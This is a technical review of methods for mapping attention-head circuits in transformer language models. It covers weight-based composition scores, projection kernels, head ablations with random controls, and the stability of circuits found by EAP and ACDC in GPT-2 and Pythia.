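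Suppose a group has a median of 0.040 and a MAD of 0.002. An edge with a score of 0.045 is far above the chance level of 0.036 but has a $z$ of only 1.7. An edge with a score of 0.050 has a $z$ of 3.4. Wang converts the $z$ values to p-values and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to each of the three inputs. The resulting cut-offs are between 2.8 and 3.2, and 1,051 of the 28,512 edges (3.7%) pass.

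The median and the MAD matter because a group's strongest edges hardly affect them. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, the strong edges inflated the standard deviation by up to five times, and 61% of the selected edges dropped out. Another robust measure of spread gave nearly the same selection as the MAD, with 986 of its 987 edges among the original 1,051.

The 5% error rate depends on the scores of unremarkable edges following a normal distribution, which we cannot confirm from the weights alone. If their distribution has a longer upper tail, more than 5% of the selected edges will be unremarkable.

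The groups also combine edges at different depths. An edge from layer 0 to layer 1 shares a group with one from layer 10 to layer 11, although Wang's results show that heads at the two ends of the model align with others in different ways. This could help explain why selected edges link 12.5% of the pairs that are 11 layers apart but only 6.4% of the pairs in adjacent layers. Wang takes the higher rate over long distances as evidence of long-range communication. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* also reports high composition scores between distant layers, but treats them as an obstacle to reading the diagram.

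### Head 4.11 as a key sender

Head 4.11 ranks first among the key senders into all five of Wang's induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10). Wang built the map without using any known circuit, so this result is independent of the path-patching evidence for the edge from 4.11 to 5.5.

Alignment between head 4.11 and a later head's keys would mean less if 4.11 aligned with the keys of most later heads. The projection-kernel study gives a reason to suspect that it does. On the study's measure of overlap, 4.11 and 4.7 both score high as key senders into many later heads. Head 4.7 attends mainly to its own position and is the model's strongest candidate for a general key sender.

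The alignment of head 4.11 with head 5.5 supports the existence of a possible edge between them, but does not yet show that 4.11 matches 5.5 more closely than it matches other receivers. The re-pairing baseline would test this by comparing those matches.

### Splitting a head into single directions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the ordinary composition score too noisy to be useful in GPT-2 small. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random heads. They suspected that heads communicate along only a few directions, whose signal disappears when the score covers the whole head. Their method works as follows:

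1. Use singular value decomposition to split a head's matrix into 64 rank-one parts, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another.
2. Compute the composition score between each part and the other head.
3. Look for parts that score far above the rest.

This worked for query and value edges in the Mary and John circuit. On the query edge from the S-inhibition head 8.6 to the name mover 9.9, one part of 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average of all 64 parts. The largest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above average, so choosing the highest-scoring part does not explain the result. On the value edge from the duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition head 7.9, two parts stood out.

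Dividing the score into parts did not work for the key edge from 4.11 to 5.5, where no part stood out. One plausible explanation is that induction has to match any token in the vocabulary with itself, which may take many directions, whereas "avoid the first name" needs only one. If so, the lack of an outlier is only weak evidence against the edge, and the undivided score works better for edges of this kind.

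Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the parts they had found. They set one part of an S-inhibition head to zero in the weights and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the right name than to the repeated one. Removing the best-aligned part usually lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. When they instead kept only one part of each S-inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 with the parts chosen by composition score, and to 0.04 with each head's strongest part. This control shows that alignment with the receiver matters more than strength.

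Their attempt to recover the rest of the circuit is less conclusive. They started from one part of head 7.9 that they already knew was important and scored every other head against it. Heads from the known circuit stood out by eye, much more clearly than with undivided scores, but they did not measure how many random heads would have stood out too. The search also requires a known part to start from.

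### Counting directions and ignoring their strength

The projection kernel goes the other way. It keeps all 64 directions of each head but drops their strengths. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* defines it as the sum of the squared cosines of the 64 principal angles between two subspaces:

$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If two heads share exactly 10 perpendicular directions and the remaining directions of one are perpendicular to those of the other, the kernel is 10. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, the paper's formula gives an average of $64^2/768$, or 5.33, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

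In the invented example above, the two senders would have the same projection kernel with the receiver, although their composition scores were 0.85 and 0.42. Ignoring strength prevents a few strong directions from dominating the score and hiding a broad overlap. However, Wang's point about unmatched keys is an argument against doing so. For a key edge, the projection kernel compares only the sender's $W_O$ with the receiver's $W_K$, so it counts key directions that no query uses.

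The study tested how well each score finds the 36 heads of GPT-2 small that have known roles in the Mary and John task. It ranked all pairs of heads by each score and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how early these heads appeared. The area would be 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, since the 36 heads are a quarter of the model's heads. The simplified composition score in the second row compares only the two matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, as the projection kernel does, but keeps their strengths.

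| Score | Query edges | Key edges | Value edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 |
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |

The composition score beats a random ranking only for key edges. For query and key edges, nearly all of the projection kernel's advantage appears when the strengths are dropped, not when fewer matrices are used. For value edges, the projection kernel is barely better than random, and two general measures of matrix similarity scored above 0.40. The projection kernel also had the best average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

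A score can do well on this test by linking heads that have any label, even if the particular edge is wrong. The projection kernel also misses some edges that path patching found. For example, it is small for the edges from the duplicate-token and induction heads into the keys of the S-inhibition heads. The test doesn't include the singular-vector method of *Talking Heads*, so the two improvements on the composition score have not been compared directly on the same labels.

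The projection kernel and the composition score agree closely over all key edges, with a rank correlation of 0.844, but among edges in the top 3% by either score, the correlation is −0.110. Selection causes some of that drop, because an edge that is only moderate on one score must be high on the other to be included. Even so, a researcher who draws the top 20 edges will get a different diagram depending on the score.

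The random baseline has the same weakness here as in Wang's map. Even the type of pairing closest to chance had a visibly different spread from random subspaces. The study therefore warns against using the random baseline for significance tests and recommends a baseline based on the observed weights, as Wang's fitted baseline is.

### How key scores change in training

Pythia's developers published copies of the models from different points in training, which allowed Wang to follow the key edges over time.

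| Training step | Pythia-160m: above / below chance | Pythia-2.8B: above / below chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% / 2% | No usable copy |
| 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 79% / 0% |
| 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 80% / 2% |
| 143,000 (final) | 50% / 27% | 55% / 14% |

Alignment above chance appears within the first thousand training steps, while alignment below chance appears only later. In Pythia-160m, the share of edges above chance then falls slightly, but the typical edge among them moves from 4 to 7 standard deviations above chance. Training seems to strengthen some early connections and remove others.

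These are averages over all key edges, so they do not show when previous-token heads begin to feed into induction heads. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the heads in a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages. The attention patterns of previous-token heads formed in the third stage and those of induction heads in the fourth. Tracking the composition score of each edge between them through the same stages would show whether the connection forms with the previous-token head or with the induction head.

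Wang's query and key scores for Pythia also have a technical weakness that his value scores do not share. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so no single matrix $W_{QK}$ describes the match at every distance. Merullo and colleagues consider query and key scores impossible to calculate cleanly in such models. Wang's formula leaves out the rotation, which is exact only for a token attending to itself, and an induction head attends to tokens much further away.

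### Possible edges and actual ones

Wang himself states the main objection to all of these scores, which is that they chart potential connections and not traffic. There are several ways for a high score to come with no effect:

- The sender and the receiver may never be active on the same text.
- The inputs that occur in practice may not make the sender write along the shared directions.
- The sender may write the same vector at every position. On a key edge, softmax cancels such a constant.
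- Both heads may have small weights. The composition score divides out their size, so a weak pair can score as high as a strong one.

A low score is more informative. If $RW$ is zero, the sender's output cannot reach the receiver directly on any text, except through the learned biases. But few scores are exactly zero, and a strong sender can still affect the receiver through a poorly aligned edge.

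One reply is that interventions based on the weights do change what the model does. The weight edits in *Talking Heads* are the most specific example. Merullo and colleagues also swapped the parts they had identified between pairs of sentences with opposite answers, which removed 97.5% of the logit difference and produced the other answer 35% of the time. Removing groups of heads from Wang's map also damages copying far more than removing random heads does.

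Wang gives further evidence from MLP neurons, which read along one direction and write along another, so $C$ is a cosine. Among 623 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small, 2,066 have a cosine of at least 0.5, where none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activity of these pairs has a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Strong alignment in the weights therefore goes with correlated activity, at least for neurons.

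He also ranked neurons by how well they align with the inputs of the five induction heads, then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked ones with their averages. He measured the effect on induction gain, which is how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. The top 1,000 neurons (2.7% of the total) accounted for 19.5% of the gain, while five random sets with the same number of neurons per layer accounted for at most 0.9%. The top 100 accounted for only 0.6%, so the ranking identifies a useful population of neurons but not individual edges that matter.

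A third experiment pooled the alignment of all heads to find the directions that the model uses most, then chose the two that carry the most information about position compared with token identity. Deleting these two directions, out of 768, removed 92.3% of the induction gain in GPT-2 small, whereas deleting two random directions removed 0.2%. The deletion also raised the prediction error on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, so the model uses these directions for more than induction.

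These replies all concern sets of edges, or directions shared by many edges, so none of them shows that the model uses a particular high-scoring edge. To show that, the researcher still has to patch the edge.

### Why single edges do not switch freely

How far apart the possible and the actual edges can be depends on how much control a model has over its own connections. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*, prove that a standard transformer has little. They describe the strength of the connection from sender $i$ to receiver input $j$ at a given token as a fixed matrix from the weights, multiplied by a number $c_{ij}$ that can change from token to token. In a standard transformer, this number always has the form

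$$c_{ij} = g_i\, g'_j$$

where $g_i$ depends only on the sender and $g'_j$ only on the receiver. The model can turn off a whole head, for example by sending its attention to a sink, but it has no separate switch for each edge.

Suppose the model needs 4.11 to feed 5.5 and 2.2 to feed 6.9, but doesn't need 4.11 to feed 6.9 or 2.2 to feed 5.5. All four heads have to be active, so $g$ and $g'$ are non-zero for all of them. If the weights also align 4.11 with 6.9 and 2.2 with 5.5, those two edges are open as well. Every active sender always has an open edge to every active receiver, except for the pairs that the weights never connect.

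A model can get around this by keeping spare heads with different fixed connections and turning on the ones it needs. Xiao and colleagues calculate how many heads this takes when each receiver input must be able to read from any one sender. With two inputs, the number of heads needed for each grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of senders. With all the inputs of a layer, it grows in proportion to the number of senders, which is impractical. Their alternative design selects which earlier outputs each head reads at every token. They report that it matches standard transformers trained with more than three times the computation, although this doesn't prove that flexible connections are the reason.

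The proof narrows the gap between possible and actual edges by showing that if the weights align two heads and both are active at a token, the edge between them is open. A researcher could therefore find open edges by combining a map of the weights with a record of which heads are active on a text. But an open edge may carry nothing, because the proof counts an edge as open whatever vector the sender writes, and a sender can write a vector that one receiver reads and another does not. For heads 4.11 and 5.5, the weights show that the key edge is available and the heads' activity can show when it is open, but finding out what passes along it requires an intervention.

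## Evidence from removing labelled heads

Path patching alters one edge and leaves a head's other edges alone. Ablation removes everything a head contributes, so it can't identify a receiver, but it can test whether the model needs the head for the behaviour that its label predicts. The test has five steps:

1. Choose heads by their label, using attention patterns or weights but not the effect of removing them.
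2. Replace the outputs of all these heads at once, either with zero or with each head's average.
3. Measure the behaviour that the label predicts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random heads, taking the same number from each layer.
5. Measure the loss on ordinary text after each removal.

If a head is correctly labelled as an induction head, removing it should make the model worse at copying repeated sequences. The same is true of a previous-token head, since induction heads depend on previous-token heads through their keys. Step 5 is needed because a model that can no longer predict anything will also fail to copy.

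### Removing 30 heads from GPT-2 small

Wang used the edges in his map to sort the heads of GPT-2 small into five communities. One of them has 30 heads, including head 4.11 and all five induction heads. To test whether this community does the model's copying, he gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The average loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first block to 0.21 on the second, an induction gain of 12.40 nats.

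He then fixed each head's weighted average of value vectors at its mean over all texts and positions, so the head wrote the same vector at every position in every text. He compared each set of heads with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads removed | Number | Rise in text loss (nats) | Gain lost | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
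| Whole community | 30 | 0.51 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 0.31 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 0.09 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other community heads | 24 | 0.21 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |

Removing the whole community raised the loss on the second block to 11.76 nats and left the first block at 12.41. The gain therefore disappeared because copying failed, not because the first block became easier. The damage extended beyond copying, as the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by 40%. Some of this rise is expected because ordinary text also contains repetition, but Wang doesn't report the loss on ordinary text for the random sets of heads for comparison.

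The contrast between 94.7% and 1.9% is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the random sets contained no heads from the community and therefore none of the five induction heads. Those five alone account for 60.8%, so almost any set that includes them would have a larger effect than one that doesn't. A harder test of the community's boundary would remove the five induction heads together with 25 random heads from the same layers.

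Removing the 25 heads without the induction heads gives better evidence. It destroyed 72.9% of the gain, while removing a random set of the same size never destroyed more than 3.5%. Copying therefore depends on heads in this community that a search for induction patterns would not have found.

### What five random sets can establish

A comparison with five random sets cannot give a p-value below 1/6. Even if 45% of all possible random sets did as much damage as the community, a sample of five would include none of them about one time in twenty. The gap between 94.7% and 4.9% is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how much the results vary across random sets.

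The effect of removing a random set of heads can vary a great deal. For the 24 other community heads, the median random set destroyed 5.6% of the gain, but one of the five destroyed 36.1%, far more than the 24 heads did. That set may have included an induction head, since the induction heads were not among those being tested. Five sets are enough to show that the 24 heads are unremarkable when removed alone. They also suggest that a typical random set is unlikely to match the whole community, but they can't show how rare a matching set is.

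Wang repeated the experiment in five other models. The last two columns of this table give the median result for five random sets of heads, first with the same number of heads per layer and then with heads from any layer.

| Model | Community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 heads | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
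| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Only GPT-2 medium gives as clear a result as GPT-2 small. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers did almost as much damage as removing the community, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community takes up more than half of the heads in 17 layers. This left too few other heads to build a matched set, so half of each "random" set came from the community. Random sets drawn from any layer avoid this overlap, but they do not rule out that the damage depends on which layers the heads come from.

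### Removing previous-token heads from larger models

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* tests the previous-token label directly in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. A head gets the label if it attends most to the previous token and gives that token at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Each of the 2,000 test sequences has 256 tokens, contains a random pair A B once, and ends with a second A. Accuracy is the share of sequences where the model's top prediction for the next token is B.

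| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The results are in the direction that the two-head account of induction predicts, but the models could barely do the task before any heads were removed. OLMo 1B got only 20 sequences right (1.00%). Removing the previous-token heads eliminated all 20 right answers, while removing random heads added 24. In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated 3.5 of the 4.8 points, so the two removals differ by only one point, or 20 sequences.

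The three values in the last column are identical to those in the paper's separate test of induction heads, which removed only three or four heads from each model. If the paper reused those values, the previous-token heads have no matched control.

One random set per model is also too few. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports nine random sets in each model for a broader set of induction heads. In Pythia 1B, accuracy after removing these random sets ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%. Removing one set therefore raised accuracy ninefold, and further tests did not explain why. In OLMoE, the range was 3.85% to 15.60%, which suggests that the 1.30% from the single random set was unusually low. In each model, removing the previous-token heads gave a lower accuracy than any of the nine random sets. This supports the label, although the nine sets were matched to the induction heads rather than the previous-token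 heads.

The same paper has a more convincing ablation in a model with 51 million parameters, trained to repeat a code word that appeared earlier in the text. Setting four heads in the first layer to zero reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four other heads from that layer left it at 84.7%. The loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 1.82 nats in the first case and to 1.80 in the second, so the two removals did almost the same general damage despite their different effects on the task. The first four heads attend to the earlier code word. They are closer to induction heads than to any of the other three roles, but they were not chosen by an induction score.

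### Removing the wrong numbers

An ablation can fail before any comparison with random heads if the code doesn't fully remove the intended head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes this mistake in existing code for GPT-2 small. The code set 64 of the layer's 768 output numbers to zero after the model had multiplied each head's 64 numbers by its output matrix $W_O$ and added up all 12 heads. Each of those output numbers mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so the code removed part of every head's output and left the rest of the intended head's output in place. The correct method sets the head's own 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication.

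Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and must supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057. The methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

Accuracy was a separate problem because it could miss the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but typically gave the right word a probability of only about 44%. Removing a head could lower that probability considerably without changing the model's top choice. On simple addition, accuracy was already 0.0%, so removing a head could not lower it. Huang therefore ranked the heads using the log-probability of the right answer, which can still change in both cases.

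The ranking selected heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, none of which is among the five induction heads that Wang lists. Removing a single selected head lowered the log-probability on new examples by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect (p = 0.001).

This p-value is less impressive because of how Huang chose the five heads. They had the largest effects on half the examples, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on the other half. Five heads from the top of a stable ranking will beat nearly any random five, whatever the heads do. The comparison would be more informative if the heads had been chosen by attention pattern, without using their effects.

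The evidence also doesn't clearly show that the five heads matter for copying in particular. Removing them affected copying by 0.139 nats more than addition, which was not clearly a larger difference than for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Much of the damage therefore seems to be general, which is plausible for heads in the first two layers, since every later layer depends on them.

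### Choosing which random heads to remove

The effect of removing a random set of heads depends on which layers they come from. In Pythia-160m, removing random heads from the same layers as the community eliminated 27.4% of the induction gain, while removing random heads from any layer eliminated 6.9%. Matching by layer controls for this, but removing an induction head could still have a larger effect than removing random heads merely because the induction head is active, if the random heads attend mostly to the first token and write little.

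*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* tests a closer match in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text as input. It selects 100 heads that attend to the part of an image that a question is about, then blocks them from attending to any part of the image. This is milder than full removal because the heads can still attend to text. The score is the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop when the image is unrelated to the answers.

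One type of random control set matched each head by layer, and the other matched it by layer and by which fifth of heads it was in when ranked by attention to images. The two best sets of heads, selected with questions such as "Find the truck", scored 0.116 and 0.126 and beat all 20 random sets of both types. Heavy attention to images did not explain the result, since the 100 heads that attended most to images scored −0.002.

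The study compared 12 ways of selecting heads. With only 20 random sets, no result could survive a correction for 12 tests, which requires at least 239 sets. The study therefore drew 250 layer-matched random sets for the two best selections. These sets had an average score close to zero and a standard deviation of 0.007, and none matched either selection (corrected p = 0.048).

A companion experiment forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how far the model's answer followed that change. On a scale from −1 to 1, individual random sets of heads, matched by layer, scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Two earlier studies of visual heads each compared their heads with one random set. Because random sets vary this much, the choice of set could have made almost any result look remarkable or ordinary.

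For the community in GPT-2 small, a useful third control would be to remove random sets of heads that raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, about 0.5 nats. If removing those sets left copying intact, general damage could not explain why the induction gain is lost when the community is removed.

### A clear pattern with little effect

Heads can share a recognisable attention pattern that the model hardly needs. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. They found "novelty heads", which attend to the symbol that occurs only once, and "repetition heads", which attend to the repeated symbols. In five of the eight sequence types, the symbol that occurs once is the right answer, so novelty heads attend to the symbol the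 model has to produce.

They removed heads in order of their resemblance to each pattern and compared the fall in accuracy with the average fall for five random sets of the same size. Averaged over the models, removing novelty heads usually reduced accuracy less than removing random heads, and was never more than 0.3 percentage points worse. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50%. Novelty heads were also less important than random heads in seven of eight other tasks, and no more important in the eighth.

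Removing the novelty heads may have done less damage than removing random heads because a large random set contains some heads that the model badly needs. Removing the 125 heads with the largest patching effects pushed Llama's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. A random set of 800 out of 5,120 heads would include about 20 of those 125, and the novelty heads may include fewer. Pinier and colleagues did not match their random sets by layer, and they acknowledge that other heads may do the same work as the novelty heads. The result is strong evidence against the idea that the pattern identifies especially important heads, but it doesn't prove that novelty heads do nothing.

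Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 percentage points more than removing random heads. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 repetition heads from Llama, accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the abstract pattern of the sequence from the later heads' outputs every time. This contradicts the explanation that repetition heads help by supplying later heads with that pattern.

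### Why removing one head can understate its role

Removing head 4.11 from GPT-2 small destroyed 1.9% of the induction gain, and removing the 24 other community heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, almost five times the sum of the two. We would expect this if either 4.11 or the other 24 heads can supply most of what the induction heads need. The small effect of removing 4.11 therefore doesn't show that its edges are unimportant. The result was more extreme in GPT-2 medium, where removing the five induction heads destroyed 4.7% of the gain and removing the whole community destroyed 93.4%.

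Backup heads can also hide a head's role. The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for the sentence about Mary and John includes backup name movers, which take over when the main name movers are removed. Wang cites such backup behaviour to explain why the effects in his communities aren't additive.

But effects can fail to add up even if no head changes what it does. Suppose two heads each add 10 to the logit of the right token, and the other 50,000 tokens have a logit of 0. With both heads, the loss is close to zero. With only one, the right token has a probability of 31%, so the loss is 1.2 nats. With neither, the loss is 10.8 nats. Either head alone is enough to remove most of the loss, so removing one undoes only 11% of the reduction that the two provide together, while removing both undoes all of it. To distinguish this from backup, a researcher would have to check whether the remaining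 heads write something different after the removal.

Accuracy exaggerates the gap between removing heads one at a time and removing them together, because it changes only when the model's top choice changes. In the small model trained to repeat a code word, removing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, or 36.6 in total. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points.

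### Why removing many heads can overstate their role

In GPT-2 small, removing the five induction heads eliminates 60.8% of the gain, and removing the other 25 community heads eliminates 72.9%. These shares can total more than 100% (here 134%) because when heads work in sequence, removing either stage breaks the whole process. If some of the 25 are previous-token heads that feed the induction heads, removing them also disables the induction heads. The 72.9% would then include copying done by the five induction heads, and it would be wrong to credit all of it to hidden induction heads among the 25.

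Removing many heads also damages the model more generally. In GPT-2 large, removing the 184-head community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. The loss on the first random block rose from 12.56 to 14.73 nats, and on the second from 0.24 to 15.77. The model predicted the repeated block worse than the original one, which is why the table gives a loss of more than 100%. A model this badly damaged provides little information about what the heads normally do.

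A larger set is also more likely to include heads with a second role. In Pythia 410M, head 11.14 counts as a first-token head because it gives the first token 287 times the attention expected from an even spread. It also gives the induction target 124 times the attention expected from an even spread. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that removing this head alone halved the model's accuracy on induction, from only 3.7%. Anyone who removed the model's first-token heads as a group would remove this one too, and might conclude that induction depends on attention sinks.

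## How far edges and labels depend on the inputs and the method

Exact patching is slow because each of the 28,512 edges between the heads of GPT-2 small needs its own final run for every pair of texts. A sample of 200 pairs takes about 5.7 million runs. Most studies that search a whole model therefore estimate the effects of edges or remove edges in a greedy search. Both methods produce a list of edges that can change with the sample of texts, the replacement values or the threshold.

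### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the intervention with a linear estimate. In the notation of Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, patching the edge from sender $u$ to receiver input $v$ changes the metric $M$ by approximately

$$g(u,v) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ is the sender's output on the reference text, $z_u^*$ is its output on the counterfactual text, and the gradient $\nabla_v M$ is the rate at which the metric changes with small changes in the receiver's input. One forward pass on each text gives all the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes are enough to score every edge.

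EAP's estimate fails when the metric responds nonlinearly, which softmax often causes. Suppose an induction head splits its attention between B and the start marker, and a sender raises B's attention score from a tie to 8 points above the start marker's. Each unit of attention on B adds 2 to the logit difference. Removing the sender lowers the attention on B from 0.9997 to 0.5 and the logit difference by 1.00. But softmax is almost flat at a lead of 8 points, so EAP predicts a fall of only 0.005 and ranks the edge near the bottom. For the reverse change, from a tie to a lead of 8 points, EAP predicts a rise of 4.00, when the true rise is 1.00.

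A variant called EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two texts. With leads of 7, 5, 3 and 1 points, the estimate in this example becomes 1.00, the correct value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the method as using points on a straight line between the inputs for the two texts. All the heads change together along that line, so the average is not exact for any single edge.

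### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) uses real interventions:

1. Start with every edge in place and choose a threshold.
2. Replace what one edge carries with its value on the counterfactual text.
3. Measure how far the model's output distribution moves. If the change is below the threshold, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise restore the edge.
4. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier replacements still in place.

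The order in which ACDC tests edges can change which ones it keeps. If heads 2.2 and 4.11 each supplied all the input that head 5.5 uses, ACDC would remove the edge it tested first and keep the other. The small losses from removing individual edges also add up. In the ACDC runs of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the threshold for Pythia-410m was 0.00025, but the final circuit's output differed from the full model's by 0.29 on the same measure, over a thousand times as much.

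The search still takes a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 447 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits and another 289 to choose thresholds. They also treated a receiver's query, key and value as a single input, so none of their edges can be labelled a "key edge".

Studies disagree on whether gradient estimates or real patching work better. Haklay and colleagues cite an earlier finding that EAP outperforms greedy patching. On the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, however, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges recovered 2% to 15%. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order on the Mary and John task, where EAP-IG circuits gave the same answer as the full model 98.1% of the time, compared with 94.7% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

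Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers turn scores into a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges, which can leave an edge into a head after all the edges out of that head have been dropped. Their EAP-IG circuits needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC's to reach half the accuracy of the larger models.

### New samples, different edges

To find out how much a circuit depends on the input, Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for the copying task described earlier (A B C D … A B C) under five conditions. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, and a control mixed the bands. They drew three fresh samples for each condition and ran ACDC on each sample. The table gives the overlap between pairs of circuits, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.

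| Model | Texts per search | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 256 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 256 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 128 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 96 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

An overlap of 0.385 means that each circuit lacks about 44% of the other's edges, even though both came from the same kind of text. The agreement is still far above chance. Circuits in Pythia-1.4B keep about 2.8% of the model's 80,581 edges, so two random circuits of that size would overlap by 0.014, and three would share about two edges. In the actual circuits, 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three samples.

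Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the lower overlap in larger models to more redundant pathways. But the larger models were also run on fewer texts because of memory limits, so sampling noise could explain some of the decline.

Word frequency made a small difference that is hard to attribute to chance. In the largest model, the circuits extracted for rare and common words had an overlap of 0.366. Circuits from two samples of equally common words overlap only slightly more, so this figure is weak evidence for two separate mechanisms.

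The circuits also functioned similarly. A circuit from one sample had 99.0% to 101.7% of its original accuracy on another sample from the same band. In a second test, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found under only one condition and added them to the edges common to all five. The added edges raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. The researchers conclude that these extra edges are by-products of the search, and call the pattern "phantom specialization".

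Other measurements of sampling noise vary widely. Haklay and colleagues ranked edges by EAP score on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, and the top 1% differed by only about 4% between subsets of the data. But Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found high variance in gradient-based scores across inputs. Sentences built from a few templates probably give steadier scores than random words do. A greedy search also keeps or drops an edge based on slight differences near its threshold.

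### What stays the same

The edges that keep changing are mostly marginal. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by EAP-IG score and counted how many fell below the top N, where N is the number of edges ACDC had kept. Of the edges found under only one condition, 59% to 84% did. Only about 1% of these single-condition edges appeared in all three samples, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to all conditions.

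The unstable edges disproportionately involved sink heads and heads with diffuse attention. The copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads, was much more stable, with 85% to 100% of it present under every condition. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend to the answer the way induction heads do appeared under every condition. These heads also had higher key composition scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did, so weights and patching agree on the textbook induction edge across samples.

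Role labels are also more stable than expected by chance. Between samples, 77% to 87% of heads keep their label, whereas two random labellings with the same proportions would agree for 31% of heads in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. A rare role can still be unstable when the overall rate is high. Only about seven of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B count as induction heads under the main criterion, so if all of them changed label, the overall rate would fall by at most two percentage points.

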